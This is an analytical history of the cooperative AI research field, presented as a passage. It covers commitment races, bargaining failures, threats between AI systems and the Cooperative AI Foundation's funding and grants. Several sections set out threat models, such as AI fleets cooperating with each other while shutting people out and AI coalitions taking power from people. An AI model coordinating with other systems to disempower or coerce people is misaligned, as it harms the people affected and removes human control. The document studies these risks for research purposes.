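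But taking preferences as given leaves no obvious place in the field for surrogate goals, which Clifton's agenda proposed for diverting threats, because they require an agent to take on a new goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk got around this in a research agenda of April 2026 by treating a change of goals as a kind of commitment, but the 2020 paper doesn't suggest this approach.

In other directions, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" is very broad, covering machine translation, auctions, voting rules, reputation scores on shopping sites, and robots that teach or learn from people. The authors concede that this may look too expansive, but reply that a research field is a bet on which conversations will be productive. A short commentary in *Nature* in 2021 kept much of this breadth. "Open Problems" gives bargaining between machines a paragraph in the part on institutions, another on negotiation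 in the part on communication, and a few remarks on fair division. It mentions maximising the product of the parties' gains as one fair rule among several, but does not include Kokotajlo's example of two systems at war because they had adopted different fair rules.

### Too much chess

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" analysed citations to show that AI researchers were neglecting cooperation. It used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about multi-agent situations by whether the players' interests coincided, conflicted or were mixed, then compared how often different fields cited each type. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10 to 15% of citations to multi-agent papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

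Part of the reason is technical. In a two-player game of pure conflict, a computer can find the best strategy with a standard method called linear programming, in time that grows manageably with the size of the game. That strategy also guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Mixed-motive games lack these advantages. They can have many equilibria, and a strategy that does well in one may do badly against a player who expects another.

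The analysis is rough, as the authors acknowledge, but it supports a point that Kokotajlo or Clifton could have made. Catastrophic conflict can't happen in chess, because there is no outcome that the players would both want to avoid. A researcher who switches from chess to mixed-motive games moves closer to the problem of incompatible threats, whatever their reasons for switching.

How much closer depends on which games they choose instead. Dafoe and colleagues recommend games of common interest as well as mixed-motive ones. Hanabi, a card game in which all the players share one score, avoids their objection to chess but doesn't involve threats. They also write that the field will point "towards social dilemmas", the class of games whose popularity Clifton complained about a few months later. The published percentages cover only pure conflict, so they don't measure how much attention bargaining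 was getting in 2020.

### Commitment as a cure and as a danger

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" differs most clearly from the 2019 argument in how it treats commitment. Dafoe and colleagues define a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises, and call it an important cause of failed cooperation. They also cite a stronger view from political science, that rational agents fail to cooperate only if they lack information or can't commit. On either view, agents need more power to commit, whereas Kokotajlo feared that AI systems would have too much.

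"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" and Kokotajlo's post both use the game of Chicken in their arguments. In the paper, one driver averts a crash by committing, whereas in the post both drivers commit at once, before either knows what the other has done, and they crash.

The paper's main argument for commitment rests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where better understanding can't help, because the players already know everything relevant, but a conditional commitment can. The payoffs given earlier for the two games allow a direct comparison:

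| Payoffs to the two players | Nobody can commit | Only one player can | Both can, without seeing the other's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Chicken | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.6 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who can both submit programs can each choose Tennenholtz's, which cooperates with exact copies of itself. If the programs fail to match, both players defect and get 0, as they would have anyway.

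For the last entry in the Chicken row, suppose each driver secretly decides whether to throw away the steering wheel before setting off. A driver who kept the wheel then sees what the other did, and swerves if the other threw theirs away. If both kept it, they play ordinary Chicken. Let p be the chance that a driver throws the wheel away. Throwing it away is worth 1.5(1 − p), and keeping it is worth 0.5p + 0.75(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.6, so both drivers throw away the wheel and crash in 36% of rounds. Crashes when both keep the wheel bring the total to 40%, compared with 25% when nobody could commit, and both drivers would be better off without the option to throw the wheel away.

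A greedy commitment helps a player in Chicken but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains nothing by committing to defect, because the other player already expects that, so the cooperative commitment is the best of the simple ones. A driver in Chicken could also make a cooperative commitment, to swerve if and only if the other driver does, which would give both drivers 1, but committing to go straight would give that driver 1.5.

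Even the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a bargaining problem, which the paper's simple version of the game hides but which appears when the players can make finer commitments. Suppose one player commits to cooperating half the time if the other always cooperates, and to defecting otherwise. If the other player accepts, they get 0.25 on average, which is still better than the 0 from mutual defection, and the first player gets 1.25. But if both players make this demand, neither meets the other's condition, so both defect and get 0.

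A better conditional commitment, such as going straight unless the other driver has made the same commitment, may not save the drivers. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why in its 2026 agenda. If a rival knows that an agent will back down whenever their demands clash, the rival can exploit this by demanding a lot. The agent may therefore prefer a commitment that it can't take back. The same agenda treats conditional commitment as a solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the Center evidently sees no contradiction between the two claims.

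Too little commitment can also be catastrophic, as the 2019 researchers knew. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's online version of the agenda, Clifton explained how a shift in power can lead to war. In the earlier example of two countries that want the same territory, war today is worth 50 to the first and 10 to the second. Suppose the first country's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.2 if it waits. War would then be worth 60 to the second country, so it would never accept a deal that left the first with more than 40. The first country therefore does better to attack now, unless the second can bind itself today to leave it more than 50, a promise from which both would gain.

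Dafoe and colleagues make the same point about great powers, and Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that commitment problems are especially likely in a conflict between people and AI. The 2020 paper therefore had the theory right, but it concentrated on how commitment prevents war and barely discussed how it can start one. Later writers covered both. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists both the inability to commit and incompatible hawkish commitments among the reasons intelligent agents fail to cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that credible commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship.

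"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" comes closest to discussing a commitment race when it considers agents who commit by taking an action that is hard to reverse. It says that because such agents usually act one after another, there is less risk that they will miscoordinate by acting simultaneously. That is true of a shop that opens in a new mall before the others decide whether to follow, which is close to one of the paper's examples. It is much less clear that it will be true of software that can bind itself in a millisecond.

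### Threats under other names

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" rarely uses the vocabulary of catastrophe. It calls the Cuban Missile Crisis a "near catastrophe" but never uses the word "catastrophic". "Existential" occurs only in the references, in the title of Critch and Krueger's agenda. "Threat" or "threats" occurs six times in the main text. "War" occurs four times, always for wars between people or states.

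Word counts can miss concerns that a paper discusses in other terms, and "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" has a section on the possible harms of the research it proposes. It defines coercion as getting something from others through threats or force, and acknowledges that research on cooperation may make machines better at it. An agent that understands others can find their weak points. Learning to send messages that others will believe can also make an agent better at lying, and whatever makes a promise credible can make a threat credible too. Clifton had given a similar warning about research on credibility. The new field kept this part of the 2019 concern mostly intact, but treated it as a side effect of the research rather than a reason for doing it.

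The section also covers other harms. People may cooperate at everyone else's expense, as criminals and price-fixing companies do. Cooperation is also hard to separate from coercion because it often depends on it. A contract, for example, works partly because the parties have agreed to accept punishment if they break it. Competition between groups may also be one of the best ways to teach agents to cooperate within a group, in which case training would make them better at both fighting and working together.

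"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" then asks which abilities help cooperation more than coercion, a question that Clifton and Sammy Martin took up in a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar in early 2022. One candidate is cheap talk, messages that are free to send and bind nobody, because an agent that gains nothing from them can ignore them. Trusted hardware that confirms what a machine has observed may favour honesty. The paper also suggests that multilateral commitment devices such as contracts, which take effect only when all parties consent, may be safer than devices that one party can use alone.

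The suggestion about contracts holds up fairly well in Chicken. Two drivers might sign a contract to swerve, or to toss a coin for who swerves, and either would give them an average payoff of 1. Neither would sign a contract to crash. A driver could still refuse to sign anything that didn't strongly favour them, and if both did this there would be no contract. But they could still swerve to avoid the crash, unlike two drivers without steering wheels.

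Material in the paper points to two weaknesses. First, two parties can sign a contract to threaten a third, much as companies in a cartel agree to raise their customers' prices. Second, one-sided and multilateral commitments are hard to separate, because several one-sided conditional commitments can add up to a multilateral one. The paper's example is a compact between American states, in which each state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. Machines that read each other's code would probably reach agreements in this way, but a machine that can write a conditional promise to cooperate into its code can also write in a threat to attack unless it is paid.

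The concern also survives, less obviously, in the discussion of delay in communication. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow afterwards set up a hotline. Delay also makes simultaneous commitment possible. Faster, more reliable ways for machines to verify each other's commitments would shorten the delay, but they wouldn't help if a system had deliberately stopped receiving messages.

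### Do coercive abilities cancel out?

After describing these harms, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large increases in cooperative ability will usually do more good than harm if they are widely shared. They give three arguments, one of which is nearly true by definition. Cooperation benefits those who cooperate, so any harm must come from its effects on others, and if almost everyone becomes better at cooperating, relatively few people are left out.

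The argument that matters most for AI conflict is that coercive abilities tend to cancel out. If two chess players take the same lessons, neither gains an advantage, whereas two people who become better at cooperating both gain. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" accepts that this argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive coercion it appeals to deterrence, arguing that the leaders who had nuclear weapons became much more careful with each other, so the weapons did not make the world more destructive.

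Chess is a poor guide here because, as noted earlier, it has no outcome that is bad for both players. In Chicken, giving both drivers the same new ability to commit reduces each driver's expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.6. The abilities cancel out in the sense that neither driver gains an advantage over the other, but both are worse off.

The argument from deterrence is stronger. Suppose a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9 instead of 0. Without the ability to commit, they now crash in only one round out of 400, because the worse outcome makes them far more careful. With that ability, they crash in about one round out of 200. The danger still deters them, but the ability to commit has doubled the number of crashes, and each crash is now much worse.

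Nuclear deterrence is therefore stronger evidence about the power to do damage than about the power to bind oneself. In the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders could still back down, and did. It would be a harder test if each side had already handed the decision to a machine that couldn't reconsider. Like the earlier calculation about dividing 100 units, the deterrence calculation also assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to commit.

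The remaining argument in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" is historical. Cells joined to form larger organisms and tribes grew into states, which the paper takes as a sign that large cooperative structures tend to do better than small, parasitic or quarrelsome ones. It also says that competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions. A state that keeps the peace among its tribes can field a much larger army against its neighbours, so a long trend towards larger groups is compatible with rarer and more destructive wars. The hypothesis might also be true of most improvements in cooperation but false of the ability to make binding commitments. The paper calls for research into when the benefits outweigh the harms, and binding commitments seem like a good place to start.

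## 2020 and 2021: how safety researchers judged the broader field

In November 2020, shortly before the NeurIPS workshop, Andrew Critch published scores for ten areas of AI research based on how much each helps humanity survive. He gave MARL, the method behind many of the new field's experiments, 2 out of 10, even though he thought most of the existential risk from AI would come from many agents acting at once.

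### The worry behind the scores

Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and formed his views over two years of writing *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* with David Krueger. Critch and Krueger (2020) observed that safety research had mostly dealt with one person instructing one machine. They doubted that the world would stay so simple, because once somebody has a powerful system that does what they want, outsiders will want a share of the control and the makers may quarrel over how to use it. The makers can also make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to build their own.

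Critch and Krueger set out two views of what happens next. On the optimistic view, people with powerful and obedient machines could coordinate by ordinary means, as governments did in 1987 when they agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On the pessimistic view, the technology would move faster than people could adapt to it. They cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing trading programs played a large part, and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind the machine gun. They didn't predict which view was right, but judged it wise to work on the technical problems before the world needed solutions.

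One of their 29 research directions concerns AI conflict directly. If rival developers' systems fight a war that leaves the planet unfit for people, Critch and Krueger treat the warring systems as a single misaligned machine, although each may be fighting for its own developer. They suggest that other AI systems might keep the peace, or that developers might be warned when their systems turn violent so that they can recall them. In the same passage they worry about the opposite outcome, in which AI systems unexpectedly form a coalition and people lose power to it.

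The report measures everything against human extinction, partly because extinction is concrete and people readily agree that it is bad. This excludes s-risks. Critch's later post used a wider definition that would include them, covering any risk at least as bad, morally, as extinction.

### Two out of ten

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, called the scores entirely subjective and said he had made them with essentially no deference to other researchers. Six of the ten areas give the pattern:

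| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (finding out what people want) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of rational agents) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (making a machine's reasoning readable) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
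| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Critch judged the "helpfulness" of research by how the world would probably use the results, whatever the researcher intended. He expected companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines, and thought such fleets might endanger society.

He made an exception for research on getting separately trained agents to cooperate when their tasks set them against each other, because it might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets that would also harm bystanders. This is close to the 2019 concern, and CLR's experiment with LOLA used much the same set-up.

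Critch had a reservation even about the exception, because machines that learn to cooperate with each other might do so without people, who would gradually lose their influence and perhaps be displaced entirely. His report with Krueger explains that this could happen because people are slow, may make worse decisions than software, and can't let others inspect their minds, whereas programs can show each other their code. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, would not cooperate with any human. Critch and Krueger proposed looking for arrangements in which a machine has no reason to replace its human partner, perhaps by giving it a program that predicts the human's behaviour well enough to be trusted.

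Some invented payoffs make the difficulty clearer. Two companies each run a fleet of machines, and everyone else lives with the consequences:

| Outcome | Each fleet gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| The fleets fight | 0 | -10 |
| The fleets cooperate and keep people involved | 3 | 5 |
| The fleets cooperate and shut people out | 4 | -10 |

A training method that gets the fleets to stop fighting and exclude people instead earns each fleet 4 points and doesn't benefit anyone else. It would look like a complete success in an experiment that adds up only the agents' own scores.

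Critch's low score for MARL applies to only part of cooperative AI. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also covers voting rules and auctions, which fall under computational social choice, and Critch gave that area 7. By his numbers, some of the subjects furthest from commitment races were the most useful in the new field, so he would have had little objection to breadth itself. But his scores do imply that a field that spent most of its effort on MARL would do little for humanity's survival, apart from the work covered by his exception.

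Critch also forecast that MARL would not be neglected at all by 2030, because training agents against each other is a good way to give learning algorithms increasingly hard lessons. If so, a charity that funds ordinary MARL is paying for work that would have happened anyway. He didn't expect MARL researchers to become more civic-minded unless arguments like his changed their minds. But he rated the area fairly high for what it teaches, since its researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make groups of agents behave. This suggests that some of them might later move on to more dangerous problems, a benefit of the broader field that wouldn't show up in a count of its papers.

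### What a name can hide

In the same post, Critch advised against using "AI safety" to mean the prevention of extinction, as some people do. He could see why they did, since almost everyone is in favour of safety and the phrase helps to build a coalition. But he argued that this special meaning wouldn't last as research on safety grew, and that the worst risks deserved attention that wasn't mixed up with the safety of self-driving cars. He also thought that ordinary safety deserved support for its own sake.

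Critch was writing about "safety", but the warning also applies fairly well to "cooperative AI". "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", from which a newcomer might have learned the subject, uses self-driving cars as one of its two main examples. If the warning was right, people who joined under the broad name should mostly have worked on everyday cooperation, and those who cared about catastrophe should eventually have wanted a separate name for it.

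Critch's argument about governance supports the opposite conclusion. He thought computer scientists could be most useful by preparing for the demands that the public and governments would make of AI companies over the next 10 to 30 years. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible more easily when the necessary technique is ten years away than when researchers have already published one. Suppose a regulator wants every negotiating agent to show, before it goes on sale, that it can reach agreements with other companies' agents. The regulator needs a test for this, and people who never thought about catastrophe might have built it.

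Readers of the post found weak points in this argument. One asked for fuller examples of demands that were actually held up by a lack of technical research. Daniel Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective, as when an established industry captures its regulator and uses the rules to keep out competitors. Another reader pointed out that makers of medical equipment already have to document every step of development for their regulator, and that governments could require the same of AI companies without new techniques. The argument seems stronger for AI conflict than for oversight in general, because in 2020 nobody had a standard way to measure whether two unfamiliar systems would bargain safely, and documentation alone wouldn't provide one.

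### Would aligned systems sort it out?

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, questioned how much of this work was necessary. In the comments on Critch's post, he described two ways problems among many parties might be solved without separate research once an AI system reliably does what one user wants. The user can be an organisation, so firms and governments could go on settling matters as they do now, with better tools. AI systems that each represent a person could also take part in markets and democracies alongside everyone else. Aligned AI might also help people negotiate and draft agreements.

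Christiano agreed that plenty of important problems would remain. He asked which of them called for technical research by computer scientists, and suggested improving institutions directly. He also favoured making AI relatively better at the tasks that help to guide society, which he counted among the most important kinds of research other than alignment. This is close to the differential progress cooperative AI's founders hoped for, so his position is not an argument against the field, though it does make it less urgent to start early on bargaining between machines.

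Sammy Martin, who later took part in the CAIF seminar with Clifton, replied that one can't know in advance whether AI needs the same institutions people do. He said experiments with learning agents in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging form of coordination that a particular regulation could prevent. He also asked why anyone would stake everything on alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he wasn't proposing that, but was trying to understand why Critch thought the alternative was so much more important even before considering how neglected it was.

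Critch gave his own answer months later. He wrote that giving everyone a more powerful agent of their own doesn't automatically make a society healthier, and may speed it towards destruction. He wanted systems that fit into society, meaning that outsiders could see what the systems were doing and that it was fair. Without this, he argued, people would fight over what each other's systems were doing. He now considered problems of this kind the most likely single source of existential catastrophe, ahead of systems that disobey their users.

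The two disagreed partly about the sizes of the risks, as Christiano suspected. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he put the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10 to 20% of humanity's potential, and said that AI could go badly in other ways but that he thought most often about alignment. Neither offered the other much evidence beyond analogies and judgment.

Their disagreement matters here because it affects how much harm dilution could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophic AI conflict has a 10% chance of happening and that a vigorous research programme could halve it. If a broader and milder field displaced half of that programme's effect, the risk would be 2.5 percentage points higher. But if aligned systems and existing institutions would remove nine-tenths of the danger without that research, only a 1% risk would remain, and the same displacement would add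 0.25 points. So if Christiano was right, broadening the field did less harm, even if the field broadened just as much.

His argument is most convincing where some authority stands above the parties. Two companies whose purchasing agents reach deadlock can go to court, but two great powers have no court that could enforce its ruling on them, and Kokotajlo expected the worst under anarchy. A wise and obedient adviser also helps only if a side consults it before committing. In a commitment race, the side that stops to ask for advice fears that it will learn of its rival's commitment before it can make its own.

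Elsewhere in the post, Critch calculates that if AI systems do something potentially disastrous a million times, such as interact with one another, we must be about 99.99994% sure that each occasion is safe to be just 55% sure that no disaster follows. Institutions that usually work may therefore not be good enough. The calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty, since most interactions between AI systems are far too small to end the world, but the one-in-200 rate of conflict from the earlier example seems very high in comparison.

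A few months later, in March 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk published Clifton's overview of its work, which addresses a version of Christiano's view, the proposal to leave cooperation to more capable successors. Clifton granted that people with aligned, superhuman assistants would be better placed to work on it, but noted that alignment might fail before anyone had such assistants. It would then still matter whether the misaligned systems carried out threats against each other. Developers might also build very capable systems without building modest helpers first, or the successors might have little time to think in a fast, competitive world.

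Clifton's best reply is probably that even aligned early systems will face a bargaining problem when they help design the next generation. People need to understand bargaining well enough beforehand to avoid locking in behaviour that makes later agreement impossible. Critch similarly called it a terrible idea to hand questions of social choice to future machines, because people who have never worked on a question are badly placed to judge whether a machine's answer is reasonable.

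Later evidence could also test this disagreement. If Christiano is right, disputes between reasonably aligned systems should mostly be settled through contracts, courts and company policies, with little need for new theory. If Critch is right, there should be serious failures among systems that each did what their own users asked.

### Shah's two verdicts

Rohin Shah was more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would be enough. Before the broader field had a name, he had commented on the preface to the Center on Long-Term Risk's narrower 2019 agenda. He wrote that working on the agenda made sense for people whose ethics give s-risks far more weight than extinction. In his view, an AI system indifferent to people would have little reason to make them suffer when it could let them die out. Conflict, and threats that are carried out, seemed to him the most plausible causes of suffering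 on that scale.

For everyone else, Shah preferred other technical safety work, because he thought a machine indifferent to people was a more likely danger and an easier one to tackle. One reader replied that parts of the agenda also applied to that danger, such as studying when people should believe a machine's commitments. Shah still didn't recommend those parts, but he softened his wording and said the agenda might be quite important for strategy research. Flo, who summarised the agenda for Shah's newsletter, was more positive and thought that work on cooperation would be useful under most value systems.

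If Shah was right about the agenda, it could never have attracted many people on its own terms, because few share the ethics that make it a priority. A broad field would then have been almost the only way to attract large numbers, and the people who joined would naturally have worked on other things.

In May 2021, when he reviewed a short article by Dafoe and colleagues in the Alignment Newsletter, Shah was more favourable. He saw three ways in which cooperative AI might reduce existential risk:

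| What improves | What it might prevent |
|---|---|
| AI systems' ability to cooperate with agents of any kind | Conflict, bargaining failures and commitment races |
| AI systems' ability to cooperate with people in particular | Misalignment, and clashes with people other than the system's owner |
| Cooperation among others, including people, with AI's help | Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change |

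Shah, a safety researcher, saw commitment races in the founders' article, although "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" never uses the phrase. But he felt best about AI that helps others to cooperate, because it left the most room for improvement. He regarded the other two areas as almost special cases of it, in which the AI system is one of the parties.

That is a reasonable way to classify the benefits but a poor guide to the research. Translation software helps people cooperate but does nothing to stop two AI systems from locking in incompatible demands. If many people in the field shared Shah's preference, work on AI as a mediator, translator or adviser would probably grow faster than work on commitment, even if nobody had turned against the original concern.

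Shah also doubted the method. He found MARL a plausible route to cooperative machines but could imagine a better one: training a large language model on text in the usual way, then using people's judgments to adjust it to be cooperative. He suspected that advanced AI might learn to cooperate in some way other than MARL, in which case results from small game worlds should have had little influence on the agents that companies eventually released. Critch had a different reservation about MARL, the field's favourite tool, because he feared what companies would do with it.

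### Common ground, and what to call it

The March 2021 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) opens with s-risks, then makes the much wider claim that more cooperative AI is "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". It cites "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" and Critch and Krueger's report in support. Clifton named field-building as one way CLR's research might do good, by making more people aware of the problems CLR considered most important.

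Critch and Krueger's work doesn't fully support the word "robustly". They listed possible harms for every research direction, and warned that work on coordination among machines would reduce existential risk only if people applied it in a way that avoided runaway schemes between AI systems. One of Critch's readers went further and noted that if alignment fails, people may be better off with machines that are bad at coordinating. There is more agreement on a narrower aim, since hardly anyone wants AI systems to carry out threats against each other, whatever they think of cooperation between machines.

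CLR's own projects kept to that narrower aim. In one, collaborative game specification, agents agree on a description of their situation, including how likely each is to carry out a threat, before they negotiate. An agent could lie at this stage to get a better deal, so each side breaks off if the other's description differs too much from its own. Clifton acknowledged that the scheme doesn't stop agents from making incompatible commitments, though it gives developers a fairly clear standard to agree on.

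Clifton didn't expect the wider movement to take over the work CLR cared about most. Very little technical research outside CLR aimed to prevent the kinds of misalignment that lead to vast suffering, and he expected that to continue for the foreseeable future. He was more hopeful that others would address cooperation failures between aligned systems. If he was right, later work should include a fair amount on bargaining and commitment but almost nothing explicitly about s-risks.

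The term "cooperative AI" became somewhat vague despite the founders' careful definition of the field. An employee of CAIF later recalled collecting descriptions of cooperative AI to prepare for the job interview, finding many different ones, and being unable to work out what the field included. After almost a year in the job, the employee had concluded that people in the field hadn't agreed on a definition.

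Some definitions of cooperative AI are in tension. The employee favoured one in which alignment makes a single powerful system behave well, while cooperative AI makes things go well in a messy world with many systems, many groups of people and conflicting values. That definition clearly covers commitment races, along with much else. Another describes the goal as "cooperative intelligence", an agent's ability to achieve its own ends in ways that also promote the general welfare. This first sounded to the employee like alignment under another name, but it made more sense when applied to social dilemmas. A newcomer who took social dilemmas as the model could easily overlook bargaining problems like Bach or Stravinsky.

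## 2021 onward: what the Cooperative AI Foundation's money paid for

On 4 May 2021 Allan Dafoe, Graepel and colleagues announced CAIF in a *Nature* commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They open with digital assistants that barely understand their users and self-driving cars that still coordinate poorly with other traffic. According to a summary by the University of Waterloo, where one of the six authors is a professor, they also want more research on social norms and on tools that promote cooperation, and want AI researchers to work with people in psychology, law and history. Rohin Shah saw commitment races in the article, but most *Nature* readers probably came away thinking about cars and assistants.

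CAIF's $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. The center renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to *Polaris Ventures* (2023), a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

On the first web page of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the funder described its purpose as enabling research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations" and said it supported CAIF's mission of making advanced AI better at cooperating, for the benefit of all humanity. The statement doesn't mention conflict, threats or suffering. Someone could sincerely have written it whether they wanted to prevent s-risks or had never heard of them.

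The funder probably cared about conflict in 2021, but the evidence is circumstantial. CLR later claimed credit for advising the funder on cooperative AI, though the Centre for the Governance of AI credits the 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues with leading to the foundation's creation. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) describes the funder as working to reduce "existential risks from conflict (e.g., via cooperative AI)", alongside the misuse of AI and the welfare of AI systems. A wiki editor wrote that description, and it may reflect priorities the funder adopted after 2021. The funder's own short profile on the jobs site Impactpool, *Macroscopic Ventures*, groups cooperative AI with governance, policy and welfare and doesn't mention conflict. The funder probably chose milder words there for a general audience.

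The Cooperative AI Foundation's language also varied. In its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), the trustees warned that coordination failures could have "catastrophic consequences". In the same passage a year later, they dropped that sentence and mentioned war and climate change as existing failures of cooperation. Both versions stated the aim of avoiding the worst cooperation failures involving AI.

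In its strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) argued that systems that are perfectly safe on their own may still do harm by interacting. It also said it wanted to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage" it, because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. This partly addresses Andrew Critch's worry about machines that cooperate with each other and shut people out.

### The trustees in 2021 and 2026

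The five founding trustees were Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Ruairí Donnelly. All five were still trustees at the end of 2023. By May 2026, only Dafoe and Hadfield remained, and Hadfield had replaced Dafoe as chair, according to the *Cooperative Ai Foundation* page on OpenCharities, a directory of British charities.

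The three newer trustees, who all joined in 2025, are Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador; Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote both of the field's founding papers; and Jesse Clifton, who wrote CLR's agenda on AI conflict. Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025 and is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. He probably replaced Donnelly, since company filings collected in Endole's *Cooperative Ai Foundation* show that Donnelly resigned and Clifton joined on the same day, 6 June 2025.

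The people who launched the field still hold a majority among CAIF's trustees. Three of the five trustees in 2021 had co-written the *Nature* commentary, and the same is true of three of the five now, with Graepel in place of Horvitz. Clifton has only one vote but probably has more influence than the other trustees, because his employer, Macroscopic Ventures, provides almost all of CAIF's income. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), Macroscopic gave $3 million that year, as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. When CAIF advertised for its first chief executive in 2026, one of the duties was to find other funders.

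Trustees also make the final decision on any grant above £50,000, after a committee that includes outside advisers makes recommendations. A year earlier the threshold was £200,000, so CAIF's staff decided many of the research grants.

Clifton's move could count as evidence for or against dilution. Someone who had spent years working on threats and bargaining failures gained influence over a much larger budget. But the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lost its leader. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a year of significant transition, in which departures also forced CLR to cut back its community-building. Cooperative AI may have gained some of its knowledge of conflict at CLR's expense.

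### Differential progress

The founders were concerned that cooperative abilities can also be used for coercion, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) turned that concern into a policy for choosing what to support. On its website, CAIF warns that an agent able to bind itself to a fair agreement could also "commit to coercive threats".

The policy therefore distinguishes cooperative capabilities, which raise social welfare across a wide range of situations, from dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities also help an agent deceive, manipulate or disempower others, so they may not raise welfare reliably. CAIF wants to fund research that advances cooperative capabilities significantly more than dual-use ones.

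This is hard to apply even with perfect information. Suppose one project would improve machines' ability to cooperate by 10 units and their ability to coerce by 5, while another would improve them by 3 and 1. The first improves cooperation by 5 units more than coercion, compared with 2 for the second, but the second has the better ratio, 3 to 1 against 2 to 1, so "relative to" could favour either project. In practice, nobody has such units, and reviewers have to guess how others will use a result years later.

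One of CAIF's grants shows the difficulty. Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard received $140,000 to study Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond as well as they can. The project aims to find commitments that lead others to cooperate. The leader may be the designer of the rules, who wants a good outcome for all, but can also be one of the players. In Chicken, for example, a self-interested leader would commit to going straight. Better methods for computing Stackelberg equilibria would help a machine find that commitment as well as the benevolent ones.

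The grant doesn't show that CAIF ignored its policy. Reviewers may have considered the risk and judged it small, since the idea of a leader who commits first is old and well known. The published lists include only successful applications, so they can't show whether CAIF ever rejected an application because of the policy.

The clearest sign of the policy is a 2025 grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop ways of measuring AI systems' ability to coerce. The grant summary contains the same point about dual-use abilities as the policy. Measuring an ability usually does less to spread it than building it. One of CAIF's calls for proposals, as copied on the funding directory Granted AI, gives high priority to understanding and evaluating the abilities and inclinations that matter for cooperation, which fits this approach. Measurement still carries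 some risk, because a developer could train a system to do well on a test of coercion.

Applied strictly, the policy might even work against the original concern. Commitment is the standard example of a dual-use ability, and it is also central to Kokotajlo's and Clifton's writing. A cautious reviewer could approve a harmless study of how agents share a pasture and reject one on how agents make binding commitments. The policy would then reduce the risk that research makes threats easier, but it would also reduce research on how to prevent them. I see no evidence that this happened, but the small number of grants on threats is compatible with it.

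### What the grants were for

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) describes 12 grants in a list last updated in December 2024. A second list (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), updated in July 2025, adds five, and the count here excludes any later grants. One of the 17 went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose funding was unusual and needs separate treatment. The other 16 total about $3.2 million, at round exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 Swedish kronor to the dollar.

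CAIF doesn't sort its grants by their relevance to conflict, so the sorting below is this reference's own. It goes by what the published summary describes as the subject of the research:

- Conflict is central if the project studies threats, coercion, incompatible commitments or escalation, or a wish to harm others.
- A project is partly relevant if it studies collusion, negotiation or commitment in general, or the theory of how agents read and influence each other when their interests differ.
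- Everything else counts as general cooperation.

| Subject | Recipient | Sum | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models acquire spite and similar goals | CLR | $97,000 | Conflict |
| Measuring coercive abilities | Uppsala | $64,000 | Conflict |
| Dangers to international peace from interacting AI agents | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | $37,000 | Conflict |
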